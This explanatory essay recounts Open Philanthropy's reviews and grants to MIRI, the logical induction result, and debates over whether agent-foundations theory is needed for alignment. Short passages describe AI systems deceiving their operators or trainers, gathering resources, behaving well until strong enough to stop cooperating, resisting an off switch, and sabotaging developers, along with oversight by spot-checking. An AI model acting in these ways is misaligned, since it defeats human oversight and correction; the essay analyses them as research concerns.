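*Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Soares, is about assigning probabilities to statements such as "the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π is 7". No program can calculate fully consistent probabilities for every statement of arithmetic, so the paper's algorithm approaches them in stages. Let $M(n,\varphi)$ be the probability it gives to statement $\varphi$ at stage $n$. One requirement of inductive coherence is that if a program can list statements $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$, each of which implies the next, then $M(n,\varphi_n)$ must converge as $n$ grows.

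One external reviewer saw no reason why this was the right requirement for a reasoner with limited resources. The algorithm's running time is double-exponential. If stage $n$ takes $2^{2^n}$ steps, stage 5 takes about 4 billion steps and stage 6 about 18 billion billion. Someone who had to decide early would also have no guarantee that the current probability was close to its final value. The other external reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier ones did not.

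Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and gave one. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms of induction. A method that treats each as an independent guess with a probability of 99% gives the first hundred a joint probability of about 37%, and all of them together a probability of zero. It can therefore never reason from the assumption that arithmetic's axioms are true. Inductive coherence avoids this problem. Soares also considered even a hopelessly slow algorithm to be progress, because he was comparing it with Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run at all.

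The adviser whose review of this paper was published asked how it would make an AI safer. The adviser argued that a system can miss a pattern and still be safe if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately. A coherent system, however, might assign certainty to something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. The adviser preferred research like the work on Q-learning, a common method for training systems by reward. Researchers had found that Q-learning tends to overestimate how good situations are, and they developed a version that corrected this.

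Soares also thought such research was worth doing, but expected other machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI. This is a reasonable argument about where a small institute can make a difference. However, it doesn't show that the neglected problem matters, which the adviser doubted.

The other paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, concerns a predictor that chooses among several forecasters but learns the right answers late. If the answer to question $n$ arrives $2^n$ steps after the question, the predictor has only nine answers by step 1,000 and 19 by step 1,000,000. It therefore cannot, in general, match whichever forecaster turns out to be best. The paper shows that it can eventually match a forecaster that makes the best possible use of the available evidence, if one is among its options.

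This paper received the harshest reviews. One external reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and found mistakes that left the main theorem unproven, though the proof could probably be repaired. This reviewer also thought it almost self-defeating for a theory about limited computing power to assume an unlimited amount. The adviser whose review was published saw no substantial technical contribution but thought somebody should explore MIRI's general approach.

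Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications. Soares had a good answer to a reviewer who asked why the paper did not use a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Suppose the questions come in runs of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, a single fair coin toss settles all the answers in a run, and the predictor sees them only when the run ends. If the latest run comes up heads, the forecaster who always says heads has by far the best record. The standard method will then confidently predict heads for the next run, although the chance is still one half. However, Soares agreed with nearly everything in the other external review, including that the paper added little to existing knowledge.

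He thought the two papers were interesting because of how they fitted together. *Inductive Coherence* respects logical relations between statements, such as the fact that a digit of π cannot have two different values. *Asymptotic Convergence* learns from patterns, such as how often each digit of π has appeared so far. The simplest methods for doing these two things turned out to be incompatible, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction. Since that result came within months, the reviewers probably underestimated what the two papers would lead to. However, logical induction's guarantees also concern the long run, so it did not answer the objection about systems that must act after a limited time.

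### What MIRI had predicted

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked MIRI what it expected. Soares answered with probabilities, and warned that he hadn't thought hard about them.

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | What external reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 25% | 65% | 10% | One clearly favourable |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two lukewarm |
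| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two unfavourable |

Several of his more specific predictions came true. Reviewers found *Inductive Coherence* mostly sound but poorly motivated. They complained that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored standard simplifications, and advisers had to guess why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty. But he had expected most readers not to understand Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, whereas its external reviewer understood it very well. He had also written that he would be "quite surprised" by serious technical flaws, but one reviewer found some in the paper he had singled out as unlikely to be incorrect.

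If the five external reviews count as one good, two middling and two bad, his numbers give that combination a probability of

$$0.10 \times 0.60^2 \times 0.35^2 \approx 0.44\%.$$

Giving each of the three verdicts a one-in-three chance on every review would have assigned the actual outcome a probability of 0.41%, so his forecast was barely better than guessing overall. For the four reviews about logical uncertainty alone, his forecast gave the outcome about 3.6 times the probability that guessing would have. MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative and mostly in line with his predictions, which is fair for the two papers on logical uncertainty but not for Fallenstein and Kumar's.

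Yudkowsky's advance comments were about how to recognise progress, which he thought consisted mainly of getting clear about problems. For example, people might start by joking about who should hold an AI's off switch, then realise that nobody knows how to make an AI indifferent to whether someone presses it. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for doing this failed completely, but Yudkowsky considered it a large step forward because later researchers knew what they had to fix.

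He also expected the techniques that would eventually work to have simple core ideas, which a reviewer could read in three paragraphs and think obvious. When a solution looked hard, he took it as a sign that MIRI's researchers were still confused. On this view, a reviewer who called *Asymptotic Convergence* easy had not identified a flaw. But outsiders could then tell a simple insight from a trivial one only by waiting to see what people build on it.

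### Why $500,000?

Open Philanthropy's staff thought one could argue for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The larger amount, probably for two years, would have let MIRI grow as fast as it could and stop prioritizing fundraising. The staff decided against it mainly because of their reservations about the research. In 2017 Open Philanthropy added that it had also struggled to judge the research's technical quality.

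They also thought MIRI often communicated undiplomatically, in ways that made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the risks, and worried that hardly anyone there except Taylor had practical machine learning experience.

Open Philanthropy's staff supported giving MIRI something partly because they might be wrong about its research. MIRI had worked on these risks for years when few others did, and if its research was better than it looked, other funders were unlikely to step in. The staff also wanted more people in the field and a wider range of approaches, and they thought MIRI's new machine learning programme might turn out better. They had not reviewed that programme because MIRI had done very little work on it yet. The grant was for general support, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), so MIRI didn't have to spend it on HRAD.

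Some of the grant was for work MIRI had already done. MIRI had written about the problem of giving AI the right values since at least 2001, and Open Philanthropy's advisers and staff broadly agreed that it deserved some support for that. MIRI's senior staff had also spent much time on the review. Open Philanthropy chose an amount close to what it expected to give academic researchers who were strong but not among the very strongest. It stressed that MIRI's research alone did not justify the comparison.

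Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, but it planned a more thorough reassessment after two. To continue funding MIRI beyond that, it would probably need to see a clearer case for HRAD's relevance, impressive results in machine learning, or some other new benefit from MIRI's work.

### Complaints about the process

MIRI's side objected to the choice of papers. Soares had listed *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as a single result because he cared about the relation between them, but different people reviewed each one. The review also omitted a paper on his list, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, which is about players who have to learn to predict each other and had been accepted by a leading AI conference. Soares gave it at least a 40% chance of a good external review, higher than for any paper the reviewers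 saw. The funder's preference for new staff and for work without Christiano had limited the choice, so the review was a poor guide to the best MIRI could do.

Some readers complained that the advisers leaned towards machine learning. All four either had a background in machine learning or favoured it as a way to align AI, and they had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The funder's staff shared this leaning and openly stated their intuition that safety research works best in close contact with the latest machine learning. The critics suggested also consulting people outside MIRI who worked on its problems, though those people would mostly have been working on them because they already found them important.

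Christiano's opinion counts against a simple charge of bias. He was developing the main alternative to HRAD, yet he tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy thought this might be because he had considered the relevant questions for longest and understood them best. If so, some of the other advisers' doubts may have come from unfamiliarity, as MIRI claimed. But even Christiano thought work on successor trust could wait, and a preference for machine learning doesn't explain the gaps an external reviewer found in a proof.

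Lewis thought Open Philanthropy had given MIRI ample opportunity to make its case. Several of the staff involved had worked with MIRI before, and he doubted that experts needed still more conversation to see the value of its research. MIRI accepted that its explanations might have been weak, but thought the importance of the results might also be hard to judge from the papers alone. Lewis made an even bet of $1,000 with the researcher Carl Shulman on whether Open Philanthropy's next review would judge MIRI's research more favourably. Lewis lost, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI.

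## Why did Open Philanthropy stay doubtful in 2017 and still give more?

Daniel Dewey wrote the promised explanation of Open Philanthropy's doubts about HRAD in July 2017. He spoke for himself and gave rough probabilities for his main claims. Colleagues, advisers and MIRI's staff had commented on a draft, and some of their comments conflicted. Dewey thought it very likely that parts of the explanation were wrong, but he chose not to revise it at length because he wanted to give outsiders something definite to criticise.

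He ended up estimating a 10% chance that HRAD would be very helpful. Three months later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, more than seven times the 2016 grant.

### From 25% to 10%

| Dewey's figure | What he was estimating | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| About 25% | HRAD's account of reasoning will apply to early advanced AI | HRAD produces such an account |
| About 20% | HRAD will significantly help people build aligned AI by the time anyone can build advanced AI | HRAD matures, and people do little other alignment research |
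| About 75% | Other research, above all training AI to reason as people do, is the better bet | Nothing further |
| About 10% | HRAD will be very helpful | HRAD matures, and people do a reasonable amount of other alignment research |

Dewey went from 25% to 20% partly because HRAD had so few supporters among AI researchers, but he did not say how he calculated one figure from the other. If the theory can help only where it applies, the two figures imply an 80% chance that an applicable theory would help significantly.

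The step to 10% is harder to reconstruct. Suppose that the better bet makes HRAD superfluous 75% of the time, whether or not HRAD would have worked. Then HRAD matters with a probability of only

$$0.20 \times 0.25 = 5\%.$$

Dewey's figure is twice that, so he apparently thought HRAD might still be valuable alongside the other research. He mentioned that some parts of it, such as logical uncertainty, might prove necessary for making learned reasoning reliable.

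Dewey called 10% the figure relevant to decisions, but it assumes that HRAD reaches maturity. A funder also has to consider how likely that is. If the chance were one in three, the overall chance of HRAD being very helpful would be about 3%. Dewey didn't estimate the chance of HRAD reaching maturity, although the 2016 reviewers had been unimpressed by MIRI's progress.

### Why the theory might not apply

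HRAD aims for a complete set of axioms for some aspect of reasoning. Dewey could not find a case where such axioms had helped anyone predict, explain, fix or avoid a problem in a real AI system. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI was promising much more than inspiration. He acknowledged that perhaps too few people had tried, and said that successful attempts would be most likely to raise his estimate.

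Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used. He pointed instead to Bayesian probability, which is a stronger precedent but covers only one part of what HRAD was meant to describe.

Dewey also thought it would be extremely difficult to connect the leading AI systems of 2017 to any complete set of axioms. Researchers who had tried to describe modern machine learning this way had generally learned less than those who did other theoretical work or experiments. A practical system could only approximate the axiomatic ideal, and might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Even a correct description might be useless. For example, a neural network that learns to predict its next input may in theory approximate Solomonoff induction, but knowing that may not help anyone see how the network will fail.

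Much of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the machine learning of 2017, and he didn't know how to get evidence about that. The most capable systems since then have also been neural networks, so by his reasoning the figure should now be lower.

He treated the lack of supporters as evidence because AI researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed. At the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, for example, people were publishing papers on how to specify values and how to keep AI open to correction, so MIRI's unusual style and distance from universities had evidently not put them off.

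But Dewey knew of a counterexample in MIRI's work on decision theory. He was fairly sure this work was a very significant step forward in philosophy, mainly because a few philosophers who had examined it seriously told him so. Yet hardly any other philosophers championed it, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. HRAD might lack support among AI researchers for the same reasons. Dewey rejected this explanation partly because he had no comparable group of experts who had studied HRAD closely and thought highly of it.

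### The better bet

Dewey called the alternative "learning to reason from humans". He relied heavily on Christiano's writing but meant a broader family of methods. Developers usually train an AI to get good results, and it picks up some way of making decisions in the process. Dewey wanted them to train the reasoning itself, by having the AI match human demonstrations or earn human approval for how it reasons.

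A very harmful decision would then have to result from a series of steps that people endorse. People also use rules of thumb and sanity checks when they aren't sure which theory of decision-making is correct, and an AI could learn these too. Developers could also train the AI to recognise unfamiliar situations, or actions that might do serious harm, and to consult people more often in those cases. None of this seemed to Dewey many orders of magnitude harder than what AI systems could already learn.

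Dewey expected this approach to cope better with unforeseen problems because researchers wouldn't have to notice and solve every important problem of reasoning beforehand. The argument depends on human approval being a reliable test. Yudkowsky objected to Christiano that a long procedure can have a harmful result even if nobody sees anything wrong with the individual steps. Dewey called his own arguments loose. He accepted that learned rules might be much harder to rely on than formal ones once an AI was far more capable than people, and noted that hardly anyone had studied this.

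Dewey therefore thought HRAD could wait mainly because some other approach would probably make it unnecessary. Even if that was wrong, and the lack of a theory left people exposed to many unknown problems, he thought it more likely that some would show up in earlier, weaker systems than that all would stay hidden until AI was extremely powerful. He expected researchers worried about advanced AI to notice these failures, and they could then turn to the theory.

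He made an exception for an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop cooperating. The other failures might also be too rare or too late to be useful warnings, or might not point clearly to a missing theory. MIRI thought its theory might take many years, so a failure two years before the first dangerous system could show that people needed HRAD without leaving them time to develop it.

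### Why pay for a 10% chance?

A research programme with a 10% chance of being very helpful can be a good use of money if the stakes are high and nobody else will pay for it. Dewey thought other funders and AI researchers were much more likely to neglect HRAD than other safety work.

A less promising project can be the better one to fund if it is less likely to find another funder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a more popular project has a 30% chance of being very helpful and an 80% chance of finding another funder. A grant to it adds 0.30 × 0.20 = 6 percentage points to the chance of a very helpful result. If HRAD has a 10% chance of being very helpful and a 20% chance of finding another funder, a grant to HRAD adds 0.10 × 0.80 = 8 points.

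MIRI could also expand as soon as it had the money, whereas other safety grants tended to take up a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time. But Dewey expected most of the benefit of its technical grants to come from bringing more people into the field who understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. HRAD did little to bring them in because few AI researchers found it attractive. On balance, he was significantly more enthusiastic about funding other safety work than HRAD.

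Dewey's respect for MIRI's researchers also kept his estimate from falling further. He had talked with them for five years and thought it would be a mistake to give them only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than he was.

He wanted enough HRAD research to continue for people to find out if it was more important than it looked. MIRI was already about the right size for that, so he was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow. In practice, this meant postponing most of the work while keeping a small group that could expand later.

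### Logical induction

The new evidence behind the October grant was a review of logical induction, MIRI's method for handling logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner as a kind of stock market. For every statement $\varphi$ in a formal language, traders can buy a share that is worth one dollar if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false. The price on day $n$, $P_n(\varphi)$, is the probability the reasoner gives to $\varphi$ that day. Meanwhile, a slow process, such as a proof-search program, keeps adding theorems to a list $D_n$.

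Traders make money from bad prices. Suppose the market always sells "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents, and the statement joins the list on day 10. A trader who buys one share every day never has more than $5 at risk, and after day 10 gains 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can profit without knowing which statements are true. If the list contains "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" but settles neither $\varphi$ nor $\psi$, ten shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents cost $5 in total. At least one of the two statements is true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

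Let $T_i$ be the trader's purchases and sales on day $i$, including the cash. Let $W$ be any way of labelling statements true or false that fits the list so far. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of values

$$\Bigl\{\,W\Bigl(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Bigr) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ fits } D_n \Bigr\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. This set contains everything the trader's holdings might be worth on any day, as far as anyone could tell at the time. A lower bound means that the trader's risk is limited, and the lack of an upper bound means that the possible gains are not. The market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Here "efficiently computable" means that the time needed to work out the trades for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

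Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this requirement. The program goes through a list of all the efficient traders, puts each on a budget, and merges them into one large trader in which those further down the list count for less. On day $n$ it sets prices at which the large trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, however the statements turn out. The large trader's total gains therefore never exceed

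$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 1$$

dollar. If some efficient trader could exploit the market, the large trader would exploit it too, because it contains a scaled-down copy of the same strategy. Since the large trader cannot gain more than a dollar, no efficient trader can exploit the market.

Such a reasoner has to spot patterns before it can check them. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take vastly longer with each new input, so that checking the hundredth case could take centuries. Once the reasoner has learned the pattern, it will be nearly certain by day $n$ that the $n$th output is 0, 1 or 2, because otherwise a trader could profit from its uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues compared this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could verify some of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims and then begin to trust the rest.

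"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that people had wanted from a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical claims, some of which contradict each other. The paper's algorithm has 12 of them. The researchers designed it only to be computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten properties followed from those two. This suggests that the paper's definition of logical induction captures something real about reasoning.

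### What it proves about self-trust

Logical induction also gives a stable answer to a puzzle Christiano had raised about the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". In the market version, the sentence is true if its price on day $n$ is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other price, no price would balance the market. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required each trader's orders to change smoothly as the price changes. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between. With a new sentence of this kind each day, the price gets so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

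They proved that the reasoner also trusts its own future beliefs. Roughly,

$$P_{\text{now}}\bigl(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\bigr) \gtrsim p.$$

For example, the reasoner may think today that $\varphi$ is unlikely. But its probability for $\varphi$, given that it will later assign $\varphi$ a probability above 95%, is already about 95% or more. It assumes that its future self will have a good reason for that later probability. The exact theorem allows exceptions for paradoxical sentences, on which the reasoner can expect its future self to be wrong. Löb's theorem rules out the corresponding kind of trust for an agent that relies only on proofs.

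The results support Christiano's view that a good reasoner would learn to trust arithmetic from experience. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, a logical inductor becomes nearly certain that nobody will find a contradiction in it within any number of steps a program can compute. But it never becomes certain that no contradiction exists at all.

However, trusting one's own later beliefs is only part of trusting a successor, which may reason differently or have different goals. A logical inductor has no goals and makes no decisions, so the theorem does not show that an agent could rely on its successor's actions.

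Logical induction was also impractical. Garrabrant and colleagues compared it with Solomonoff induction and called its running time abysmal. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and no program can calculate in general how long to wait. People could use such a program to decide whether any given statement is provable, by searching for a proof while checking whether the statement's price rises on schedule. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide this.

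The algorithm also can't be told to concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers. Its creators left open how to reason about what would follow if something false were true, which a decision theory for deterministic agents needs. They hoped practical methods would come later. Some widely used machine learning methods combine many predictors and reward the accurate ones, which is also the basic idea of Solomonoff induction.

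### One very positive review

Open Philanthropy said it renewed MIRI's grant early, and increased it, largely because of a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. At least one of the funder's close advisers and the machine learning community in general considered the reviewer outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical research. It did not name the reviewer or say what they admired.

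This review was much closer to the evidence Dewey had for MIRI's decision theory and lacked for HRAD, though it came from one person and concerned one result. Open Philanthropy said it would not normally make such a large grant to a laboratory because of one review. It gave this one extra weight because it already thought well of MIRI's judgement, values and early work on AI risk.

Open Philanthropy had also worried in 2016 that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, since it had made few other grants in the field. By October 2017 it had recommended several more, so this concern mattered less. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget.

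Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research, and its technical advisers still disagreed with MIRI on balance. It said only that the case for MIRI's work having "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" had become much more robust, which is compatible with Dewey's 10% estimate. The review did not supply a clearer case for HRAD's relevance, one of the things Open Philanthropy had wanted to see before continuing.

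The review is mainly evidence of technical quality. It raised the estimated chance that MIRI could solve hard problems, and so the chance that HRAD could mature. If it doubled the chance of HRAD maturing from 20% to 40%, and Dewey's 10% is the chance that mature HRAD would be very helpful, the overall chance of HRAD being very helpful would rise from 2% to 4%. That could justify a much larger grant even if nobody had changed their mind about whether HRAD would apply to real systems or whether other research would make it unnecessary.

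MIRI's agenda listed logical uncertainty as an open problem in December 2014, and its researchers had a strong partial solution by September 2016. This progress is weak evidence about whether the work could be deferred, and its speed could even be an argument for waiting. If a handful of people could do that in under two years, researchers might be able to start later, when they knew more about what advanced AI would look like, and still finish in time. But the remaining problems might not be as quick to solve, and the solutions would still have to fit together.

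### Larger grants without a new assessment

| Date | General support for MIRI | Basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | Staff decision after the expert reviews |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | Staff decision after the review of logical induction |
| February 2019 | $2.65 million over two years, including an addition in November | Combined judgements of a committee |
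| February 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | Combined judgements of a committee |

The four grants total about $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 to support programmers while they retrained for work on AI risk, but this grant was not specific to HRAD.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy changed how it set the size of grants to organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. A committee of staff and outside advisers replaced the single programme officer, and Open Philanthropy averaged its members' views (MIRI 2019). MIRI's grant was originally $2,112,500, and Open Philanthropy added $540,000 in November.

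The 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had received. Together with the second half of the 2019 grant, it came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget, according to MIRI (2020). About $1.46 million was to come through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, and other funders supplied the money.

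The rising amounts do not show growing confidence in HRAD. In both 2019 and 2020, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as before. An average can also rise because a few members are very enthusiastic, and MIRI could spend the money on whatever research it liked.

### Theory of a different kind

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, with a deadline in January 2022, sought projects that work with deep learning systems, the kind of AI that people were building. It offered up to $1 million per project over two years. But Open Philanthropy had not given up on theory. *New roles on my team*, a later recruitment notice from its technical safety team, gave alignment theory as an example of a subfield in which a new member might specialise.

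A larger call in 2025 came closer to MIRI's way of thinking. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) announced plans to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. It said that many current safety techniques would probably fail once AI became capable enough, because they rely on the AI being unable to outsmart people completely. A sufficiently capable system might, for instance, deceive the people whose feedback trains it. Open Philanthropy doubted that ordinary engineering would solve this, and said the problem seemed to need fundamental research towards "a more principled theory" of how AI systems behave.

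This weakens Dewey's case for waiting, because he had expected that if AI learned from people, theory would have little to add. He was thinking of training an AI's reasoning, beyond just rewarding its answers. Even so, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the same call, acknowledged that researchers had failed to make language models consistently obey rules such as never deliberately sabotaging their developers.

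But the funder wanted a theory of trained systems. Under the heading "Trust from first principles", it pointed out that people trust nuclear power plants and rockets because of tested theories, and it wanted something similar for AI. One of the two topics was why trained models behave well in some new situations and badly in others. The other was how to estimate the chance of very rare misbehaviour from a model's internal workings. If a model does something terrible once in a billion runs, testers would need about a billion runs to expect to see it once, so they need another way to estimate the risk.

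Someone could make progress on both topics without knowing how an ideal agent should reason. Proposals closer to HRAD would probably have fallen under conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI or entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. The funder was open to both kinds of proposal but warned applicants that it would set a high bar and encouraged those with other options to choose something else.

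## What did the two sides actually disagree about?

Neither side expected the first very capable AI to work by proving theorems. In his comments on the 2016 reviews, Soares wrote that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for using it to express claims such as "this program outputs 7". Soares also agreed with Open Philanthropy's advisers that, by default, people would not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned.

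They agreed about the danger too. In early 2017 Taylor compared MIRI's views with Christiano's in a post that listed 18 intuitions, four of which she thought both sides shared. A highly intelligent system can have a silly goal, and one found by brute-force search will probably have values far from human ones. Whatever its goal, a very capable system has reason to gather resources and deceive its operators. For an objective that sounds useful, the highest-scoring option will usually be strange and harmful. Patching one such failure tends to lead to another. Christiano wanted to defer HRAD even though he expected misaligned goals by default.

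### Soares's diagnosis

Soares guessed that two beliefs explained most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisers'. He expected far more difficulty than they did in aligning a smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He was also more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI was built first. He had in mind a change about as big as the move from expert systems, which follow hand-written rules, to deep learning.

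MIRI's priorities made the most sense if alignment requires a theory and research can influence what developers build. If research can't influence developers, the theory may end up describing machines that don't exist. There is also little reason to try to influence developers if they could align their systems without a theory. Deep learning has remained the dominant method, which counts somewhat against Soares's hope of influencing developers, though only a handful of people were trying to change the method.

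Yudkowsky was pessimistic about alignment partly because a capable AI has an incentive to correct flaws in its own reasoning, so a safeguard that relies on such a flaw may disappear as the AI improves. For example, if an AI leaves its off switch alone only because it underestimates how often people will press it, the safeguard will fail once its estimates improve. Christiano could reply that his agent would defer to people because it wanted to, not because of a mistake it might later correct. Yudkowsky, however, doubted that deference would survive as an agent became more intelligent.

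### Taylor's comparison

Taylor listed intuitions because she thought people could agree more easily on how compelling an intuition was than on a whole research programme. Soares confirmed that six of them resembled some of his main reasons for working on highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Several of the contrasts between intuitions bear on whether HRAD can be deferred.

MIRI thought ordinary AI research tends to produce systems that handle a confusing problem without showing anyone how to solve it. For example, a neural network trained to predict which mathematical claims are true has to deal with logical uncertainty somehow, but its makers don't learn how. Christiano's view was compatible with this. He took the success of deep learning as evidence that AI systems acquire good rules of reasoning most effectively by learning them. On both views, developers were unlikely to produce a theory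 of good reasoning on the way to capable AI, so the two sides disagreed about whether the lack of one would cause problems.

MIRI also wanted confidence in an AI's alignment to come from understanding how the AI reasons. Taylor's example was minimax, the rule of choosing the move whose worst possible result is best. People could have found this rule by observing their own thinking during a game, so they can see why a program that follows it made its move. MIRI found it hard to imagine what could justify trust in an AI without a comparable account of general reasoning.

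Christiano's alternative was for people to oversee the AI by checking some of its decisions. Only a small fraction need checking, so a person might spend an eight-hour day on a decision that took the AI one second. Checking one decision in 28,800 would then take as much time as the AI spent making all of them. Earlier AI systems could also help with the checking. This gives people evidence about what an AI does, but it is less clear how it would show them why the AI does it.

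They differed, too, over whether HRAD's problems were part of the alignment problem at all. Soares thought the whole AI problem could be stated in terms of a function

$$f : Q \rightarrow \mathbb{R},$$

where $Q$ is the set of possible actions and $f(q)$ is how good the universe will be if the AI takes action $q$. The AI has to find an action for which $f(q)$ is large. It can't calculate $f$ in full, so it has to reason under logical uncertainty. Decision theory is needed to say which function correctly captures "if the AI takes this action". He found it worrying that nobody knew how to do either of these things properly, even in principle.

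Christiano saw no clear argument that an AI had to solve such problems to serve people's everyday wishes. An AI could help people even if they don't yet have a decision theory or a single scale for ranking outcomes. Soares's function shows that his topics apply to any agent, but not that AI designers need the theory. To argue that they need it, he also had to rely on his belief that aligning a superhuman system is much harder without it.

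The two sides largely agreed on one problem. Taylor called a task a learning problem if people could score the AI's output with less than about two weeks of work. Many important tasks don't meet this definition, but people can still do some of them. For example, scientists make predictions about galaxies that nobody can visit, so fairly simple rules of reasoning seem to work even where nobody can check the answer directly. A brute-force search might find systems that use such rules but have bad goals.

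Christiano mostly accepted that an aligned AI would have to acquire these rules as well, and he favoured theoretical work on how it could do so, though with different methods from MIRI's. Taylor considered this a great deal of progress. She suggested that theorists might find an algorithm far too slow to use, which Christiano's training methods might then turn into a practical agent. Neither side wanted to put off this piece of theory.

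The two sides also disagreed about what good reasoning is like. MIRI's researchers thought that something that looks messy can turn out to have simple principles. Christiano suspected that the details of good reasoning were as messy as biology, which has a few large regularities, such as evolution, but is otherwise hard to reduce to simple rules. Most later attempts to find the decisive point of disagreement started with this one.

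### Momentum or fitness?

In September 2018, Richard Ngo named MIRI's side of this contrast "realism about rationality" (the date is from *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki). In his comparison, a realist about rationality thinks intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is also a useful concept, but no biologist can write a simple formula for an animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body, its genes and its surroundings.

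Ngo was sceptical at this point, though by 2026 he was defending the search for a theory. Intelligence looked messy to him in people, animals and neural networks. He recognised that human reasoning works in many areas evolution never prepared it for, which suggests some general principle. But an animal can also do well in a new habitat without there being a formula for its fitness.

Abram Demski, one of MIRI's researchers, replied that he thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but that the difference didn't matter much to the value of MIRI's research. Biologists have no formula for fitness, yet the theory of evolution still explains a great deal. If a similar theory applies to agents, he wanted to know about it.

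The question mattered more to Daniel Filan, a former MIRI intern. He expected a theory of limited reasoners about as neat as electromagnetism, and said that otherwise he would be more interested in studying deep learning by experiment. So some supporters of the theory relied on the belief Ngo had identified, but at least one of the people developing the theory did not.

After Demski replied, Ngo again argued that perfect rationality might be an unhelpful ideal, just as a biologist would learn little about real animals by studying an organism that lives forever and has endless offspring. He came to see the dispute as mainly about how much people can learn about the AI systems they are worried about by studying arbitrarily high intelligence.

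Demski partly agreed, but pointed out that logical induction describes a reasoner that has limited computing power and keeps improving, so MIRI was already moving away from the perfect case. He described MIRI's method as starting from ideal rationality and making it more realistic. Ngo doubted that this would make much progress if the ideal itself made no sense.

None of this settles whether the theory can wait. People might need a theory before they build capable AI even if only Demski's looser kind exists, and they might be able to leave the work to an aligned AI even if Filan is right that there is a neat theory to find.

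### How much can people build on a rough theory?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had a more practical objection. People build complicated things using layers of abstraction. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can ignore how the computer adds numbers because the answer is almost always right, and other programmers can use that program without knowing what is inside it. This works only if each layer behaves very predictably.

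A rough theory can still help with questions directly about its subject. Evolution tells doctors that overusing antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria, for instance. Shah called this building one level above the theory, and thought it was very hard to go two or more levels up. Some arithmetic makes the point. If a rule is right 95% of the time, it is good enough for a single question. But if a design works only when 50 such rules all hold, and their errors are independent, its chance of working is

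$$0.95^{50} \approx 8\%.$$

He thought advanced AI was at least two levels above MIRI's work, because the theory would first have to change machine learning, and machine learning would then have to produce the AI. He expected any theory of rationality to be too imprecise to build on across that many levels.

Filan answered that people had used inexact theories of liberty to design governments and inexact theories of management to run companies. Shah counted governments and companies as one level above the theories. Filan also pointed out that engineers can allow for errors if they know their size, which is why a computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail. Shah doubted that a theory of reasoning would come with useful error estimates, because theories of deep learning mostly didn't.

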